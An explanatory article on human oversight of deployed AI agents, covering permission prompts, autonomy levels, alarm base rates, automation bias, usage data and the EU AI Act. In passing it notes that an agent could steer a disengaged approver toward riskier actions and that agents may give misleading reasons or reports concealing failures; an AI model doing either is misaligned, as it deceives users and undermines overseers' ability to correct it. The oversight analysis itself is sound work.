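# Human oversight of deployed AI agents: who should intervene, and how much people can check

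## What overseeing a deployed agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Human oversight means that a person monitors, approves, interrupts, corrects or reverses what the agent does. Engineers have debated the human operator's role in automated plants since at least the 1980s. The EU's AI Act has since made human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk AI systems, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Agents have made oversight a very practical matter because they can do harm directly, for example by deleting a folder, whereas a chatbot's wrong sentence does no harm until somebody acts on it.

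### One task from request to result

Suppose a company's bill for shared cloud storage keeps growing, and the office manager asks an agent to clear out the files nobody has needed for three years but leave the contracts alone.

An agent works in a cycle that differs little between products. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the AI company's coding agent, describes three phases (gather context, take action, verify the result) that repeat until the task is complete. The language model cannot access files directly. It receives the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and it produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as "list everything in this folder, with dates". A surrounding program, the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then uses the longer conversation to produce its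 next call.

In the storage case, the first call lists the folders and shows 40,000 files. The model then plans to find every file that nobody has modified in three years, delete those files, and report the space saved. One call filters the list, another deletes 3,100 files, and a third measures the remaining space. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call, and the manager reads that the job is done. GitHub documents the same loop for its Copilot agent, in which the program runs the tools mechanically and the model's output determines when to stop.

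The plan is mistaken because people may still need a file that nobody has modified. A signed lease, for example, can sit unchanged for a decade and still be needed.

### Where a person can step in

The earliest chance to catch the mistake comes before anyone types a request. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has allow rules, which let an action run without a question; ask rules, which force a question; and deny rules, which block the action in every mode. A deny rule on the folder with the leases would have saved them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, whose oversight took four forms, ranging from advance controls to later review. One developer keeps a deny list for things the agent must never delete.

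The manager's instruction to "leave the contracts alone" is a much weaker limit. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The storage mistake is probably easiest to catch at this stage because the whole error is in one line about modification dates, but the user has to read that line carefully.

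Once work starts, the person may see permission prompts, each a request to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A refusal does not end the task. The agent receives it as the result of the call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a manager who refuses one bulk deletion may then be asked to approve it in smaller batches. Recent versions usually start in a different mode, in which an automated reviewer, a separate model, makes most of these decisions in the person's place. The reviewer's default list of actions to block includes mass deletion on cloud storage.

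A person can also watch the agent's steps and interrupt. Pressing Escape cancels the command in progress. A typed correction reaches the model only after the running commands finish, which is too late to save the files if one of those commands is the deletion.

Sometimes the agent asks the user a question, such as whether the files of departed employees count as old. The answer can supply information that nobody thought to mention at the start, but the user can't control whether the agent asks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode with the automated reviewer nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This mode spares the user tedious prompts, but it may also prevent some useful questions.

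That leaves reviewing the finished work and undoing it. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that the snapshots do not cover files changed by a command-line instruction, and they do not cover remote systems such as databases either. For both reasons, they cannot undo a command that deletes files from cloud storage. The leases can be recovered only if the company or its storage provider kept copies.

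### Builder, deployer, overseer, end user

The builder develops the model or the agent product and can change how it behaves for all users. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides who supervises it. The end user is the person the agent does a task for, who may have no technical training. The overseer is whoever is responsible for checking the agent at a given moment, whatever else they do.

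In the storage case, the AI company is the builder, the employer is the deployer, and the office manager is the end user. The manager is also the overseer, only because the prompts appear on the manager's screen. A freelance programmer who runs an agent on a laptop is deployer, overseer and end user at once. Larger firms split the work further. One developer in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to ask another team to set up the agent and, as far as this person knew, had no say in which model it used. Someone in that position reviews the agent's work but doesn't control its settings.

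Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that nearly all of it currently falls on the user, who has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. Their position paper doesn't measure how oversight is divided. It does point to a good deal of industry guidance and on-screen text that tells users to review, audit and double-check, though users mostly lack the means to do so.

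### Five roles for the user

The builder partly decides how much the user does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. This is separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while an agent with only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column of the table applies each level to the storage task.

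| Level and role | What the user does | Controls the product must offer | The storage task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | User-managed planning; the user invokes or approves each action | The manager goes through the folders and asks for a list of the largest files in one of them |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent; can take over any part at any time | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | The manager sorts the legal folder while the agent sorts old photographs |
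| 3. Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences; requests changes but may be unable to take over | Ways to give rich feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent drafts a deletion list and asks which departments still use theirs |
| 4. Approver | Responds only to failures, missing credentials and consequential actions | Approval requests; conditions that the user can set | The manager gets one request: delete 3,100 files? |
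| 5. Observer | Watches the activity log | An emergency off-switch | The manager reads in the log that the files are gone |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. It traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for regulation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, so most still fall short of the top of the scale. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of the observer level outweigh its benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a sealed test environment or material so complex that a user's intervention would add errors.

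The approver level matters most for oversight, but the paper proposing the scale leaves that level's hardest problems open. These are how to keep users from rubber-stamping, how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and what happens if an agent with aims contrary to the user's gradually gets a disengaged person to approve riskier actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that although the approver appears to have less to do than the collaborator, each approval, done properly, requires the person to judge the step as an expert in the task would, and to know what the agent has already done and where the plan is heading. A collaborator learns the history and plan while working with the agent, but an approver has to reconstruct them at every prompt.

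The scale also describes only the role of the user, meaning whoever issued the request, and omits others who watch the agent, such as a security team. Two agents at level 4 may therefore have very different oversight. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's guide for practitioners, suggests setting the level by how quickly someone will notice an error and how cleanly they can undo it. By that test, the storage task should get less autonomy than its routine nature suggests.

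### Rare dangers and false alarms

Dangerous actions are hard to find because most of what an agent does is harmless. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 5 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 0.5%. An alarm flags 80% of the dangerous actions (its detection rate), so it catches 4 and misses 1. It also flags 5% of the 995 harmless actions, which adds about 50 false alarms. The overseer therefore gets about 54 alerts, of which 4 are real.

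With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

which comes to about 7% here. A more sensitive alarm hardly changes this. If it caught all 5 dangerous actions, 5 alerts in 55 would be real, or 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% does far more: it leaves about 10 false alarms, so that 4 alerts in 14 are real. The escalation rate, the share of all actions that go to a person for a decision, falls with it from 5.4% to 1.4%.

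An alert of this kind also stops nothing until a person acts on it. If an alarm flags 4 of 5 dangerous actions and the overseer refuses only 3 of those 4, together they stop 60% of the dangerous actions, although the alarm detected 80%.

One reason a manager might approve the deletion list is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. The manager sees a folder named "leases" on the list and approves anyway, assuming there was a good reason to include it. This can happen at the first prompt. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval, takes longer and can set in after, say, fifty prompts where "allow" was the right answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's own users stop paying close attention to what they approve over time. Osmani's explanation is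 that all approvals feel alike, whatever they are for. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, also from Anthropic, which sells the automated alternative, reports that the automated reviewer did at least as well as developers who click through prompts.

### The operator's leftover tasks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) anticipated much of this in its discussion of chemical plants and flight decks. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

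Both jobs are harder than they look. Skills fade without use, so an operator who was once experienced may be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Operators learn how the process behaves only by working with it and seeing what happens. They also need time to understand its current state. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. And operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running does. The irony of automation is that it leaves the operator with the rare, hard cases and takes away the practice needed to handle them.

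People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers who made operators keep a written log, to force them to look, found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same can happen to someone who clicks "allow" on forty agent requests in an afternoon.

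Bainbridge's short paper is about control rooms, but its point about knowledge also applies to office work with agents. A manager who cleared the storage by hand every spring knew where the leases were, but may no longer know after a few years of delegating the job. The paper's point about manual skill, the fine timing of valve adjustments, does not carry over in any obvious way. Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to agents directly and cite signs of fading skill and attention, though much of that evidence concerns AI use in general, such as essay writing with a chatbot. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work or practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, which few employers are likely to find intuitive.

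### What each person knows

The office manager knows that the company has leases, that they count as contracts, and that losing them would be a disaster. The manager probably does not know that an early instruction can drop out when the harness summarises the conversation, or that the undo function ignores files deleted from the command line. An engineer at the builder, or in the company's IT department, knows both but has never heard of the leases. The manager could therefore spot a problem in a file list that the engineer would miss, while the engineer could spot one in a command.

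Putting the two in the same room would help with one clear-out, but they still could not read through 40,000 file names, and a deployer may have many agents working on the same afternoon. People who study or sell these systems disagree about which of the two should have the power to stop the agent, and about who or what should choose the few lines that a person reads.

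## The case for leaving control with the user

A request leaves out much of what the person wants. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is clear and looking on Amazon is a reasonable plan, but the user may know that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger. A better agent might find that out for itself, but it could not find out that the user is moving house on Friday and needs the parcel at the new address unless the user has written that down somewhere.

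Users may not fully know what they want at the start. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight may see that it leaves at five in the morning and decide that cheapest was the wrong criterion. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm work with an agent and found that their idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed along the way. Some changed the plan after the agent had delivered its "final answer", and the researchers had to adjust their scoring to match. Partly for this reason, the researchers expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve. An engineer at the company that built the agent can't check a result against a standard that the user is still working out.

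Payments, deletions and messages in the user's name raise a separate issue of consent. Someone who sells a neighbour's car without asking has acted without consent, even if the price was good and the neighbour meant to sell it that day. Builders already treat these actions differently from others, though mostly for practical reasons. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending messages, deleting files and making purchases among the actions that may need extra review, because they can affect other services, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* advises users to supervise closely when money, important files or messages sent in their name are involved.

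The argument from consent is probably the stronger of the two. An agent that remembers a user's habits will need to ask less often what the user meant, but correctly guessing what the user wants does not give it permission to act. Mozannar and colleagues similarly believe that human involvement will remain essential for preserving human agency, even as agents become more capable and reliable.

### What the user can do at each step

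Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype that a Microsoft Research team built to study how people and agents work together. Its agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. In the team's main example, an employee needs to book the next day's shuttle to work.

After the employee types the request, a lead model called the orchestrator checks whether it is clear and sends back a question if it isn't. The orchestrator then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary sentences. These are easier for users to read than program code, though code would have allowed more flexible plans. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot by editing the steps or typing a message, and nothing runs until the employee accepts the plan. The designers argue that because an agent may work for minutes or hours, fixing a misunderstanding in the plan takes far less time than fixing it in the result.

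While the agent works, the employee can watch its steps and a live view of its browser, and can pause it. The employee can also take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat, then tell the agent what has changed and let it continue. This gives the user more power than a permission prompt, because they can do a step correctly instead of only blocking it. The agent asks the employee to enter payment details and approve the booking before it goes through. Afterwards, the employee can review the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle, and can save the plan for next time.

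The agent can also interrupt the user. The software treats the user as one of a team of agents, and a written description specifies when the orchestrator may hand the user a step. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the description so that the agent asks for clarification or help only after other agents have failed. They settled on this description through informal testing, because nobody has data on when an agent should interrupt. The builder therefore decides part of what the user will control before the user starts.

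A standing allow rule covers actions that the agent has not yet proposed. In ChatGPT, an approval card describes the app and the proposed action, and the user can deny it or allow it once. Some personal accounts also offer "always allow". Someone who chooses that while the agent is filing receipts has also agreed to other supported actions in the same app next month. OpenAI does not offer this option for actions that require additional safety review, or to members of company-managed workspaces. For desktop apps, users can remove access they no longer need from a list of always-allowed apps, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Some products also let the user delegate approval decisions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prompts go to the user by default, but the user can choose a setting that sends eligible ones to a reviewer agent.

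### OpenAI's browser agents

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, relied on the user in three ways. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained it to ask for confirmation before finalising anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. In sensitive settings, such as the user's email or bank account, OpenAI switched on "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. The user took over the browser to log in, and the system captured no screenshots while the user typed the password.

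OpenAI also tested how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have. The agent did so in 91.0% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The test measures only whether the agent asks, so an agent that picks the wrong printer, asks for confirmation and gets a careless yes still passes.

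OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now refers people to ChatGPT Work, where the agent can use a "cloud browser" on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the current controls. By default, the agent asks before it visits a new website. A user can instead let ChatGPT check each address and ask only when one looks unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Permission to visit a site does not cover what the agent does there. OpenAI says ChatGPT will still ask in the chat before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or takes another step that is hard to reverse. The agent also asks the user to take over when it is stuck, and the user can request a link to take over at any time. Users enter passwords in a separate form whose contents the model cannot see.

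The main change is that nobody has to watch the agent. Cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer, and it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI's description of it doesn't mention a watch mode, which the company said in 2025 it might revisit as other safeguards developed. A sign-in carries over to later tasks until it expires, so the agent can work inside an account while its owner is asleep. Users who want to follow along can use the built-in browser in the desktop app, where they and ChatGPT can see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

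### Approving and supervising

Approving every action and supervising with the power to interrupt differ mostly in what happens when the user does nothing. If the user goes to lunch, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that is only supervised keeps working and may finish something the user would have refused. Watch mode combined the two by requiring the user to be present but not to approve each click.

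Supervision makes sense when the user has time to react or can undo the result. A programmer can let an agent rewrite some code, run the tests and discard the changes, but the office manager can't undo the deletion of 3,100 files. This is presumably why OpenAI still requires confirmation for payments in a product that no longer needs the user to be present. Approval also takes more effort as tasks get longer. An agent that takes 200 actions would need 200 decisions from the user, most of them trivial.

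Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users move from one approach to the other. It uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on the Claude models. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but almost all of them concern programming. The API data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could analyse only single tool calls, without connecting them into sessions, and much of this analysis rests on a random sample of 998,481 calls. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for manual approval by default, so users had to switch the prompts off themselves. Anthropic made automated review the default on most of its paid plans later, in August 2026.

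New users (fewer than 50 sessions) let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The median turn is about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

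On the API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, although it could not measure experience on the API. Both percentages are upper bounds. When staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement.

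Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for both in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table leaves out the rarer reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
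|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
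| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their minds about the requirements | 5% |

Claude's reasons for stopping lend some support to the argument from intent. Choices between approaches and unclear requests account for 48% of its stops, and often only the user can settle such questions, although a good engineer could settle some of the technical ones. Changes of mind account for 5% of interruptions, which is less than one might expect from the argument. People may mostly change their minds between turns, when they don't need to interrupt. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

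### Do experienced users supervise well?

Because auto-approval and interruption both rise with experience, Anthropic infers that experienced users keep up "some form of active monitoring". That seems fair, but it doesn't show that they monitor well. An interruption shows only that the user did something, and the study did not count the errors that users caught or missed.

Experienced users could interrupt nearly twice as often as new users and still correct a smaller share of errors, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose 10 of a new user's 100 turns contain an error. The new user interrupts 5 turns, and if 32% of those interruptions supply corrections or context, as in the table, that makes 1.6 corrections for 10 errors, or 16%. At the same 32%, an experienced user who interrupts 9 turns makes about 2.9 corrections. But experienced users may take on harder work, as Anthropic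 notes. If 20 of their 100 turns contain an error, they correct about 14%. Other error rates would give the opposite result, and the study's data don't show which rates are realistic.

Interruptions may also have risen partly because users on auto-approval have to interrupt to stop a bad command, while users who see a prompt before each command can refuse it. Anthropic's post reports interruptions but not refusals, so it doesn't show whether experienced users step in more often overall. It also doesn't show whether the people who interrupt are the people who auto-approve. Even among users who had reached 750 sessions, more than half of sessions may still have involved some manual approval, and a good share of the interruptions could come from those sessions.

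The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Most of them were presumably professional programmers or very keen amateurs, and they may have been good at watching an agent from their first session. They were also watching it write software, the kind of work that is easiest to check. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, and that the shift to supervision may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

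The study's intervention counts are hard to interpret without error counts. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this fall as a sign that Claude earned more independence, and the higher intervention rate among experienced outside users as a sign of attention. Both interpretations may well be right, since the first figure tracks a changing product over time and the second compares users by experience. But if experienced users had intervened less, Anthropic could just as easily have interpreted that as trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, which may be fine or alarming depending on how many of those turns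 went wrong.

All of the data come from one provider, which also sells the product. Claude judged task complexity, human involvement and the reasons for stopping. Privacy rules kept staff from checking the underlying records by hand, apart from some validation on internal data. The rates of auto-approval and interruption are more reliable, since the product can record them without a model's interpretation.

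Anthropic concludes from the study that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Many users switch the approval prompts off when they can, which shows they would find such a rule burdensome. But the figures can't show what problems users had caught through the prompts before switching them off.

### Errors the user doesn't see

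The main objection to leaving control with the user is that people can correct only the errors they notice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe someone who uses Magentic-UI to buy museum tickets. This user can change the plan, take over the browser and refuse the payment. But if the agent has selected the wrong day, or the museum is closed on the day the user asked for, these controls don't help until the user notices the problem, which requires reading the date as well as knowing what they wanted.

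A defender of user control can accept all of this and still argue that some decisions belong to the user, however well the user makes them. People are free to buy the more expensive ticket or send an unwise, angry letter. A reviewer who caught twice as many mistakes would still have no right to spend the user's money. This argument seems right for decisions that mainly affect the person who makes them. It is much weaker for the office manager, whose mistake would lose the company its leases, or for an agent that emails a customer's records to a stranger.

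Consent also requires the user to have some idea of what the agent is about to do. Someone who approves tickets for Sunday, thinking they are for Saturday, has not really agreed to go on Sunday. Another person or software could point out the wrong date before payment and still leave the choice of day to the user.

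## The case for correction by builders and trained staff

An agent that books museum tickets for the wrong day has probably made the same mistake for other visitors, because they all use the same model, harness and standing instructions. A visitor who notices the mistake can correct their own booking, but the builder can change the instructions or the booking tool and so correct it for everyone, including visitors who would not have noticed before their visit.

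Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent carries out a million tasks and 1,000 of them fail. If users catch and correct 15% of the failures, 850 remain. If users catch nothing but the builder releases a fix that prevents 70% of the failures, 300 remain. To match that, users would have to catch and correct 70% of the failures, and do so again in the next million tasks. If the builder releases the fix and users also correct 15% of the remaining 300, 255 are left.

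The 70% figure is probably too high if the failures have little in common. A builder can fix a thousand failed bookings with one repair if they all come from the same misread date format, but if they fail for many different reasons, the builder will probably fix only the common ones. The builder doesn't have to spot every case, though. If users catch 150 failures and report one in five, the builder has 30 reports, which should be plenty to find a misread date format. The argument therefore doesn't require experts to be better than users at spotting errors in a single run.

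Consumers are badly placed to make such repairs. Someone whose ticket has the wrong date can see the mistake but usually not its cause. The model may have misread the request, the website may have changed its calendar, or the harness may have dropped an instruction. Finding out requires the record of the run, some knowledge of how agents work, and more time than most people would spend on a museum ticket. Even the professional developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had difficulty reviewing code written by agents, and sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although 13 of the 17 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers expect people with a less accurate idea of how agents work to find oversight harder still. That seems likely, but the study included only experienced users of agents, and 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers'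 own company.

Trained staff at the deployer cannot change the model, but they can look at many customers' runs, switch off a feature, and tell the builder what has gone wrong. They also know things the builder doesn't, such as which hotels the company has a contract with. Testing before release cannot replace them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost more than most deployers can afford. A builder, however, can spread that cost over all its customers.

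### A wrong booking date

Suppose that in February a customer in London asks a travel company's AI agent for a hotel room in Boston on "4/5", meaning 4 May. The hotel's American website treats that as April 5, and the agent is about to book that night at a non-refundable rate.

| Who | What they should see before payment | What they should see if the booking goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | "One night, 5 April (you wrote 4/5), $240, no refund", with a choice to confirm or change | A plain record of the booking, any way to cancel it, and a button to report the problem |
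| Travel company's trained staff | Nothing, unless the booking breaks a company rule | The complaint, the record of this run, similar complaints, and a switch to suspend bookings on that site |
| Builder | Nothing | The full trace, a way to replay the run, and a count of the same error across customers |

The builder's engineers need the full action trace, which records the agent's plan, steps, tool calls and stated reasons. Here it would include the customer's words, the text of the booking page, the exact characters the agent typed into the date field, and the versions of the model and harness. The engineers could see from the trace that the agent had copied "4/5" unchanged.

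They also need replay, which lets them restart the run from a saved point and change one thing at a time, without charging anybody's card. One replay proves little because a language model's output varies from run to run. But if the error appeared in 40 of 50 replays with the original date tool and in 2 of 50 with a new one (invented figures again), the engineers would have good reason to release the new tool.

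Whether the case deserves this effort depends on how many others are like it, so the builder needs to classify failures by cause. If the support desk files the complaint under "wrong booking", it is grouped with unrelated problems, such as customers who changed their minds and hotels that sold the same room twice. Somebody may notice the common cause if the complaint is instead filed under "ambiguous date", along with a missed dentist's appointment and a parcel that arrived a month late.

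Incident reports from users and deployers supply the cases. After a fix, builders need monitoring to see whether it works for real customers and whether it has broken something else, because a change that reaches everybody can also harm everybody. For example, a tool that assumes the British order for every customer in London will fail the Americans who live there. Anthropic recommends that builders invest in monitoring after release, arguing that tests before release could not have produced many of the findings in its study of agent use.

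### What should reach the consumer

The customer in London needs none of this material. On this view, an agent should interrupt a consumer only when the next action is irreversible, goes beyond the request, or depends on something only the consumer knows. A readable log and an undo function are enough for other actions.

The Boston booking meets two of these conditions, since the hotel gives no refunds and only the customer knows which day they meant. Even if cancellation were free, the agent would still have the second reason to ask. It should also ask before adding $30 of travel insurance that the customer never mentioned, even if the customer could cancel the policy the next day. It can open twelve hotel pages, sort them by price and fill in the customer's name without asking.

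Irreversible actions seem to be fairly rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would have to stop only once or twice for approval of an irreversible one. The rate may well be higher for consumer agents. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and an agent that shops and sends messages presumably takes more actions that can't be undone. The figure also depends on Claude's judgment of each call, based on the context it could see.

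Builders can make irreversible actions rarer still. If a storage product keeps deleted files in a bin for thirty days, the office manager can recover the leases after a careless approval, and other customers can recover their files too, as long as someone notices the loss within the month. A short delay on outgoing email similarly gives people time to cancel a message. Perhaps the best reason to look to builders is that they can give people time to find a mistake after approving it.

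The log should be a plain-language record of the tool calls that actually ran. For example, "Booked one night, 5 April, $240" is more useful to a customer than forty lines of page requests. The agent's own account is a poor substitute because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents can give misleading reasons for what they did or write reports that conceal failures.

The rule for interruptions is hard to program because part of it depends on interpretation. A builder can list payments, deletions and messages in advance, but the agent has to judge whether an action goes beyond the request. Anthropic encourages builders to train models to recognise their own uncertainty, and trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but this won't help when an agent has confidently misread a date such as "4/5". Builders should probably require agents to ask about known sources of error, such as any date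 with two possible readings.

### Blame without control

When an agent causes harm, people are likely to blame whoever was supposed to be watching it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can happen to people who have little control over the machines they supervise. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a whole system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

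One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that the clogged pipe at the start of the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

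The other is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

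Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects that they received most of the blame when they had only part of the control.

Permission prompts could easily have the same effect. Elish mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal for a self-driving car that would change lanes only after the driver approved the move by clicking the turn signal. A customer who clicks "confirm" under "5 April" approves the date in much the same way. The travel company can then truthfully say that the customer approved it, without mentioning how many other dates its agent has misread.

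Operators sometimes escape blame for a machine's errors. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, while technicians saw a message saying it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and partly because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the story became public. An AI agent's user will often have a weaker defence, because the right information was on the screen, at least briefly.

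Elish draws the concept from a few famous accidents, and it describes how the press and the public, mainly in America, assign blame. She leaves legal liability aside and doesn't estimate how often operators get more blame than they deserve. Her examples also complicate the case for giving oversight to trained staff, because they involve plant operators and airline pilots, who are trained. If the travel company gave the "confirm" button to an employee who clicked through 400 bookings a shift, a different person would take the blame and little else would change. The employee would also need enough time and information to judge each booking, and the power to stop the agent.

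### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk AI systems between the provider, which is roughly the builder, and the deployer.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider. Under the amended text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button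 or something similar.

Deciding what counts as a safe state takes some thought when the system is an agent. If an agent stops after cancelling a customer's old hotel booking but before making the new one, the customer has no room.

Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. It's hard to say what would satisfy this requirement, and a builder might claim that a warning label is enough. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision. The article requires a set number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border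 control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Training alone is not enough, because an employee who recognises a bad decision but needs a manager's permission to stop the system lacks the authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must report this and suspend use. Such reports would help a builder find failures that recur across customers.

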